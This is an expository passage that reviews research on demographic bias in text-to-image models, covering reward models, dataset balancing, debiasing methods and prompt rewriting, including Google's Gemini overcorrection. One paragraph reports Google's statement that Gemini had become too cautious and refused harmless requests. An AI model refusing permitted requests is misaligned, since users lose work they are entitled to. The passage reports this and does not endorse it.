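*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) traced one such bias to the people who rate images. Forty-seven participants ranked sets of four faces that were all presented as generated, although half were real photographs. Even among the photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. The effect was weaker but still present when they were asked about picture quality instead of aesthetic preference.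 Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings could have influenced those ratings.

Reward models also tended to give higher scores to attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial features one at a time and measured how the scores of five preference-trained reward models changed. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of them, at 0.49 to 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, whose rating instructions put less weight on personal taste.

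They then trained a face generator to score higher on PickScore, another reward model, and compared its pictures from the same starting noise before and after training. The faces became younger and more female, and faces labelled non-white often became white. In a separate test, they left the generator unchanged and adjusted only the starting noise to raise the score from HPS, a third reward model. Of 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Even with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the same method raised the average predicted attractiveness of one generator's faces from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

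Competition between developers could reinforce this. Public leaderboards rank generators by asking users to choose between two pictures, and Mannering and colleagues report that most open models on a leading leaderboard have had some preference training. When they simulated such a ranking from their participants' choices, attractive generated faces scored about 124 points higher than less attractive real ones. They chose the faces to create a large difference in attractiveness, so the simulation shows that attractiveness can distort such a ranking but doesn't measure how much it does in practice.

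Racial bias can also enter through data on people's preferences. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) examined how gender and ethnic biases in this data pass into reward models, using pictures of the same activity, such as baking, that varied the person's ethnicity and gender. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2025 paper's finding that the preference data behind HPS and PickScore favoured some groups over others.

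Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested the effect of steering a picture with a reward model. They searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian female doctor from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", then adjusted the noise to raise the reward. Of the pictures that first showed someone labelled non-White, 89.2% showed someone labelled White after optimisation with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Most pictures that first showed someone labelled White still did after optimisation.

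The reward models seem to set the direction of the change, rather than the pictures simply returning to the generator's default. When Abdel Magid and colleagues reversed the optimisation to lower the score, non-White people mostly stayed non-White. The exact percentages are less certain because CLIP supplied the race labels and HPS is a version of CLIP, so the labels and the rewards may share errors.

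The effect on gender varied. ImageReward turned more than 39% of the women into men, while Mannering and colleagues found the opposite with HPS. The two studies used different reward models, and one prompted for people at work while the other prompted only for a face. Occupational stereotypes might push images of people at work towards men, and attractiveness might push images of faces towards women.

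Reward models can introduce each of the three kinds of bias. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest even for descriptions such as "dishonest", which would tend to make other groups rarer whatever the prompt. VQAScore, which measures how well a picture fits a text, ranked White people highest for favourable descriptions and much lower for unfavourable ones, which is an association. To look for intersectional bias, Abdel Magid and colleagues fitted this equation to the scores s of closely matched pictures:

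$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender}) + \text{error}$$

The coefficient β₃ measures what the separate effects of race and gender don't explain. Of the 30 descriptions with the largest race-by-gender effects, an average of 23 per reward model were occupations. A preference for men in a job can therefore be stronger for one race than for another. The reward models also gave higher scores to faces whose gender matched that of most American workers in the job.

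Optimisation can also sexualise the people in pictures, a change that counting the members of each group would not reveal. When Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised pictures for PickScore, the share that software flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The optimisation removed some women's clothes, although the prompts described ordinary activities such as holding a phone.

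Preference training can push generated faces toward white women, which might help explain why Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew mostly white women for neutral prompts in Balestri's test. But GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly white men, and outsiders can't compare either model with a version from before its later training.

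## Whether the categories call for different remedies

If imbalance, association and intersectional bias are different problems, fixing one should not fix the others. We can test this with arithmetic on the invented datasets. Suppose a developer deletes pictures until a dataset satisfies one of three rules: equal numbers of men and women overall, equal numbers of men and women in each role, or equal numbers of pictures from every cell in each role.

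| Dataset | Equal overall | Equal in each role | Equal cells in each role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 men and 200 women, no association | Repaired | Repaired | Repaired |
| Equal numbers, mostly male doctors | Unchanged | Repaired | Repaired |
| Associations that cancel out | Unchanged | Unchanged | Repaired |

Equalising the overall numbers of men and women does not correct stereotypical or intersectional bias. The strictest rule, which requires equal cells in every role, corrects all three biases because it also makes the numbers of men and women equal in every role and overall. A developer who could always apply this rule wouldn't need to know which bias the data had.

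The strictest rule and the middle one both discard a lot of data, though. In the dataset with 80 male and 20 female doctors, the developer has to delete 60 of the male doctors. That leaves 440 men and 500 women, so the developer also has to delete 60 women who aren't doctors to restore the balance. The strictest rule also needs a label for every attribute and role that matters, and web pictures seldom come with such labels.

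### Balancing the data behind CLIP

The most direct experiment on trained models comes from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who wrote a program that gives each picture a weight q, chosen to satisfy two conditions as nearly as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k - \pi_k)] = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k - \pi_k)\,y_r] = 0$$

As in the definitions of the two biases, s_k marks pictures of group k, π_k is the group's target share and y_r marks pictures of role r. The first condition sets the group's share of the whole dataset to the target, and the second does the same among the pictures of each role. If the target is equal shares, women must be half of all the people pictured and half of the doctors. The program then picks pictures at random according to their weights, a step that removed about 10% of the data.

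Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, a Google collection. They trained some models on only the original data or only the balanced data. They switched others from one to the other after 10% or 90% of training, to show how quickly CLIP learns and unlearns a bias.

The measure of imbalance in a model was how strongly it favoured the label "man" over "woman" for 8,000 pictures from a general collection, few of which show people. Association was measured by comparing how well each occupation matched photographs of men and photographs of women.

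A model's general preference for one gender depended heavily on the data it had seen last, so balancing only the final tenth of training corrected it effectively. Stereotyped associations weakened gradually as the total time spent on balanced data increased, whether that data came first or last. A developer could therefore correct the general preference with a short extra round of training, but would have to balance the data from the start to do much about stereotypes. A developer who balanced the first 90% of training and finished on ordinary web data would lose much of the correction to the general preference.

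CLIP might indirectly associate pilots with men even if the data shows equal numbers of male and female pilots, because cockpits look like machines and other pictures connect machines with men. In some datasets, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore also removed the links between gender and proxies such as "computer" and "briefcase". This further reduced the general preference for one gender, but the associations with occupations were worse than after balancing without proxies. They suspect that the extra conditions conflicted with the original ones when the program couldn't satisfy them all.

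This is good evidence that imbalance and association behave differently in a model, but not that they need different remedies, because the balanced data corrected both at once. The experiment covered only gender and occupation, so it can't show how balancing the data would affect images of a combined group such as South Asian women.

Even full training on balanced data left most of the association between gender and occupation in place. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also trained SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, on ten billion examples, with and without balancing. They showed each version images of a man and a woman and asked which of them had a given job. The table gives the largest gender gap for any occupation, in percentage points.

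| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---:|---:|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Between 72% and 88% of the gap remained. The balanced data included the proxies, which had made associations worse in the earlier models, so removing them might have narrowed the gap further. Indirect links that nobody had thought to list could also explain some of what remained.

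Balancing removed many pictures of people, which made CLIP slightly better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions. SigLIP, trained on data that had passed a stricter quality filter, improved slightly at both tasks.

CLIP and SigLIP match pictures with text and don't generate images. Many generators use CLIP's text encoder, so a balanced CLIP might make them less biased, but the study didn't test this. The closest evidence on generators is weaker. Maluleke and colleagues' face generators reproduced the racial mix of their training data, which suggests that balancing the data corrects imbalance in the output. OpenAI reports that loosening filters that had removed too many pictures of women made DALL·E 3 less biased against generating women, but it gives no figures. Neither case distinguishes a default from a stereotype.

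### Links that resampling misses

Balancing works only on what somebody has labelled. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) examined resampling, which repeats or drops pictures until each labelled object appears equally often with men and women. Dogs, pizzas and sofas could each be balanced this way while pictures containing all three still mostly showed men. A model could also learn from unlabelled features, such as a picture's colours or the distance between a person and an object.

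Their alternative was to change the people and keep the scenes. They masked the person in each photograph and had a diffusion model paint in a man for one copy and a woman for another, so that every scene appeared equally often with both. The diffusion model had its own stereotypes, so they made 30 versions for each gender and used filters to keep the one that best fitted the description and preserved the original objects and colours. Human judges found the objects similar to the original in 57% of cases with all the filters and 9% without them.

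Using 28,487 photographs, they tested this on ResNet-50, a network trained to list the objects in a picture. "Leakage" measures how much more the network's lists reveal about a person's gender than the correct lists do, and 0 is ideal. The ratio is how many times as often the network predicted one gender as the other when the person was hidden, and 1 is ideal.

| Training pictures | Leakage | Ratio | Accuracy score |
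|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 13.4 | 6.3 | 66.4 |
| Some repeated | 9.7 | 3.8 | 62.6 |
| Some dropped | 12.2 | 2.0 | 58.3 |
| Original plus repainted | 8.1 | 4.6 | 66.9 |
| Repainted only | 7.5 | 1.1 | 66.0 |

Resampling reduced the bias but also the accuracy, especially when it dropped pictures. Repainting reduced the bias more and lost almost no accuracy. One method that changed the training procedure instead of the data reduced leakage to 3.3, with an accuracy score of 63.3.

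Training on a mix of original and repainted pictures worked less well than training on repainted pictures alone, apparently because the network learned to associate traces of the repainting with women. When Hirota and colleagues repainted a random body part in the test photographs, the ratio of men to women predicted by the network trained on the mix fell from 3.7 to 1.5, although the actual ratio hadn't changed.

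These results fit the idea that balancing one labelled link at a time can't remove a bias that depends on a combination of attributes. But Hirota and colleagues tested models that label and describe pictures, and they treated gender and skin tone separately. An image generator trained on pictures of repainted people might learn to reproduce flaws in the repainting as well as the better balance.

### Three corrections for Stable Diffusion 1.5

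Luo and colleagues used their BiasIG benchmark to compare Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three corrected versions. Two of the correction methods, Fair Diffusion and PreciseDebias, are prompt-based, and the third, Finetune Fair Diffusion, trains the model further. A higher implicit score means less bias. A manifestation factor above 50 is supposed to indicate that the bias leans towards discrimination, meaning associations, rather than a general default.

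| Version | Implicit score | Manifestation factor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 86.6 | 64.0 |
| Fair Diffusion | 89.2 | 58.3 |
| PreciseDebias | 93.4 | 57.6 |
| Finetune Fair Diffusion | 92.3 | 55.9 |

The implicit score rose by 2.9% to 7.8%. These percentages understate the improvement because the scale is compressed and the original score was already close to the maximum of 100. PreciseDebias closed about half of the remaining gap, and Fair Diffusion closed about a fifth.

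All three methods also lowered the manifestation factor, but none brought it down to 50. Luo and colleagues take the drop as a sign that effective correction reduces discrimination, but it could also result from how they calculate the factor. The factor starts at 50 and moves away in proportion to the squares of the deviations from the reference shares. If a method halved every deviation, the factor would fall from 64 to 53.5, even though the mix of defaults and stereotypes stayed the same. The drop therefore shows that the bias shrank, but not that associations shrank more than imbalances.

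The two measures also rank the methods differently. PreciseDebias, which uses a language model to improve prompts, has the best implicit score, while further training has the manifestation factor closest to 50. This could mean further training is better at weakening stereotypes, but the evidence is slim because it comes from one model and a difference of under two points.

### When correcting one attribute changes another

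Correcting for race can create a gender bias. In Luo and colleagues' test of SDXL Turbo, women made up 51% of the tennis players when the prompt named no race, but between 22% and 56% when it named one of four races. If a developer used the four racial prompts equally often to diversify the players, women's share would fall to 38%, the average of the four.

Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, turned this kind of calculation into a measure called Intersectional Sensitivity. To find out how correcting ethnicity would affect gender, for example, they use these steps:

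1. Generate 48 pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a photo of an athlete", and have a question-answering model label each person's gender.
2. Measure how far the gender split is from a target, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the target is equal shares, an even split scores 0, 80% men scores 0.6 and all men scores 1.
3. Generate pictures from prompts that name each ethnicity and combine them in equal numbers, as if someone had corrected the ethnic bias.
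4. Measure the gender split of the combined pictures and subtract the result from the score in step 2.

In symbols, if x is the corrected attribute, y is the other one and w is the distance from the target,

$$IS_{xy} = w_y^{\text{before}} - w_y^{\text{after}}$$

A positive Intersectional Sensitivity means that correcting x also improves y, and a negative one means that correcting x makes y worse. For the tennis players, w rises from 0.02 to 0.23, so the sensitivity is −0.21. Shukla and colleagues found −0.40 for athletes, because one model drew South Asian athletes mostly as men. On this scale, −0.40 is a shift of 20 percentage points away from an even gender split.

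Side effects can also help. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew informally dressed librarians as happier than formally dressed ones, so varying their clothes also varied their expressions, with a score of 0.31.

The predictions are fairly good. Shukla and colleagues compared them with the results of correcting Stable Diffusion 1.4 using ITI-GEN, an existing method, and found an average correlation of 0.65. But the measure is sensitive to labeling errors, and the scores changed by 10% when they deliberately made 5% of the labels wrong.

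In the study, correcting one attribute with ITI-GEN made another worse in 29.4% of cases. The tests covered 26 occupations and eight attributes, including clothing and setting as well as gender, age and ethnicity. The study counted any deterioration, however small, so a correction with no real effect on another attribute would still appear to worsen it slightly up to half the time by chance. The figure is therefore a reason for developers to check for side effects, but it doesn't measure how often serious ones occur.

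Intersectional Sensitivity can also miss an intersectional bias, because it measures how correcting one attribute changes another's overall share, not how the attributes combine. In the dataset where associations cancel out, 80% of the female doctors belong to group A, but only 20% of the male doctors do. Combining equal numbers of female and male doctors still gives an even split between the groups, so the measure is zero.

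Shukla and colleagues built a correction method, InterMit, that uses the measure. The user chooses which attributes to correct, a target for each and how much each matters. InterMit calculates a weighted average of the distances from the targets, corrects the attribute that should best serve the user's priorities, and repeats until the average falls below 0.35. In the version they tested, each correction adds words to the prompt. To vary the setting and clothing of nurses, for instance, it uses every combination of indoors or outdoors with formal or informal dress.

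InterMit reduced the average bias in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.33, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN, and needed an average of 2.38 corrections instead of 3.15. It also produced a person in 99% of pictures, compared with 92.8% for ITI-GEN. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ITI-GEN, because it is designed to handle at most three attributes and Shukla and colleagues made it handle up to five.

Stopping based on an average bias score can leave one bias almost unchanged. For lawyers, the chosen attributes were emotion and gender, weighted equally. InterMit corrected only emotion and stopped when the average reached 0.33. The gender score could then have been as high as 0.66, which would mean 83% of the lawyers were one gender.

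The same remedy can help or hurt depending on the target. Shukla and colleagues found that varying the clothes of computer programmers in pictures from a model called Kandinsky was a large improvement (0.88) when the target was equal shares, but a large deterioration (−0.79) when the target was the mix of people in 48 web photographs of programmers. The programmers in the photographs mostly dressed informally, so adding formal clothes moved the pictures away from that target.

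Other methods correct gender and race together, with mixed results. *RespoDiff* (2025) reports that running separate corrections for gender and race together causes some interference, which mostly weakens the gender correction. Making the gender correction slightly stronger and the race correction slightly weaker almost restored the original effect. *FairImagen* (2025), which adjusts a finished model, reports that gender and race fairness sometimes moved in different directions, though a stronger setting improved both. *LightFair* (2025) reports excellent results from combining the two corrections in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, judged on six combinations of gender and race, such as Black women and Asian men. Such combinations therefore don't always need their own remedy, but a developer has to measure the results for each one to find out.

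In *BiasConnect*, an earlier version of their study, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) suggested that further training on pictures of South Asian women playing sport would be a more targeted repair for the athletes, but they didn't test it.

### Rewriting the prompt

Rebalancing and further training require access to the data or the model. As *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) points out, outsiders can therefore hardly use them on closed products. Changing the prompt is much easier, and it seems to avoid the need to diagnose which bias the dataset has. Both the dataset with too few women and the one with mostly male doctors lead a faithful model to draw 20% women for "a doctor", and adding "female" to half the prompts and "male" to the other half would correct the images in either case.

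Companies have used corrections of this general kind since at least 2022, when OpenAI introduced one for DALL·E 2. It applied when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without giving a race or gender. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The figure doesn't measure how much more diverse the pictures were.

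Prompt rewriting can easily miss the prompts that need it. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL·E 3, which expands a short prompt into a detailed one before drawing. For "a group of rich people", the expanded prompt asked for a "diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety of skin tone. For "rich people", the expanded prompt didn't mention diversity. All 20 pictures for "a successful person" appeared to show young white men.

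The language model's expanded prompts for the successful person added tailored suits and city offices but did not specify gender, age or ethnicity, which came from the image model. A single picture can therefore combine a stereotype about work from the language model with one about people from the image model.

The opposite mistake led to the best-known failure. In February 2024, three weeks after Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people, users showed that it drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google suspended the feature amid complaints from critics such as Elon Musk (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Meta's image generator had a similar problem with the American Founding Fathers.

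Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation of Gemini's image errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning involved rewriting prompts.

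In the terms used here, Google treated an association as an imbalance. If a model draws almost only white people when asked for someone walking a dog, nothing about the activity justifies it, so showing a wider range of people is a reasonable correction. German soldiers of the 1940s were overwhelmingly white for historical reasons, so that link between race and setting is accurate, and a correction that ignores the setting removes it. The distinction between the categories therefore matters for the remedy here, even though the developer never changes the training data. But the distinction isn't sufficient. A link between men and engineering is also an association, and many people would want to weaken it, so someone still has to decide which associations a picture should keep.

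More recent tests suggest that asking for diversity often replaces one extreme with another. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, gave five generators neutral prompts for five occupations, then added instructions to show diversity. They made ten pictures for each combination and labelled the people themselves. These are some of the larger changes:

| Model and occupation | Women, neutral | Women, with instruction | White, neutral | White, with instruction |
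|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagen 4, software engineer | 0% | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Imagen 4, nurse | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-2, chief executive | 0% | 100% | 90% | 30% |
| DALL·E 3, chief executive | 70% | 100% | 10% | 40% |
| SDXL Turbo, nurse | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Ten pictures are far too few to estimate a share precisely, but they are enough to detect an extreme one. If an instruction had produced an even gender split, all ten people would be women only about once in a thousand tries. Across the 25 combinations of model and occupation, the number with only women rose from 7 to 13. The instruction changed SDXL Turbo's nurses from all white to all Black but left the gender stereotype intact, since all of them were still women.

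Raza and colleagues added these instructions themselves, so the results don't show what the companies' own corrections do. DALL·E 3's neutral results may already reflect some of OpenAI's rewriting, which could be why most of the people in them were Asian and many were women. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* similarly found that 78% of the chief executives drawn by OpenAI's generator were women, while 98% to 100% of those drawn by the other three models were men. An overcorrection would explain this, but the study can't confirm it.

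Many newer generators use a language model to interpret the prompt, which can add bias even when nobody is trying to correct for it. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reports that these systems have a much larger demographic skew than other generators, with Alibaba's Qwen-Image the most biased of those tested. These systems use a system prompt, a standing instruction to the language model on how to interpret and expand what the user typed. Removing it weakened the gender associations in the text embeddings and reduced the number of demographically loaded words in the decoded text. A developer could therefore introduce a stereotype through a general instruction to add detail, and rebalancing the training pictures wouldn't remove it.

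Google's current models don't seem to have kept the broad correction of 2024, at least for plain prompts. When Balestrio tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image in January 2026 with prompts such as "a person", software labelled nearly everyone in the images as white. Raghavan had said users would want to see a range of people in response to this kind of open-ended request.
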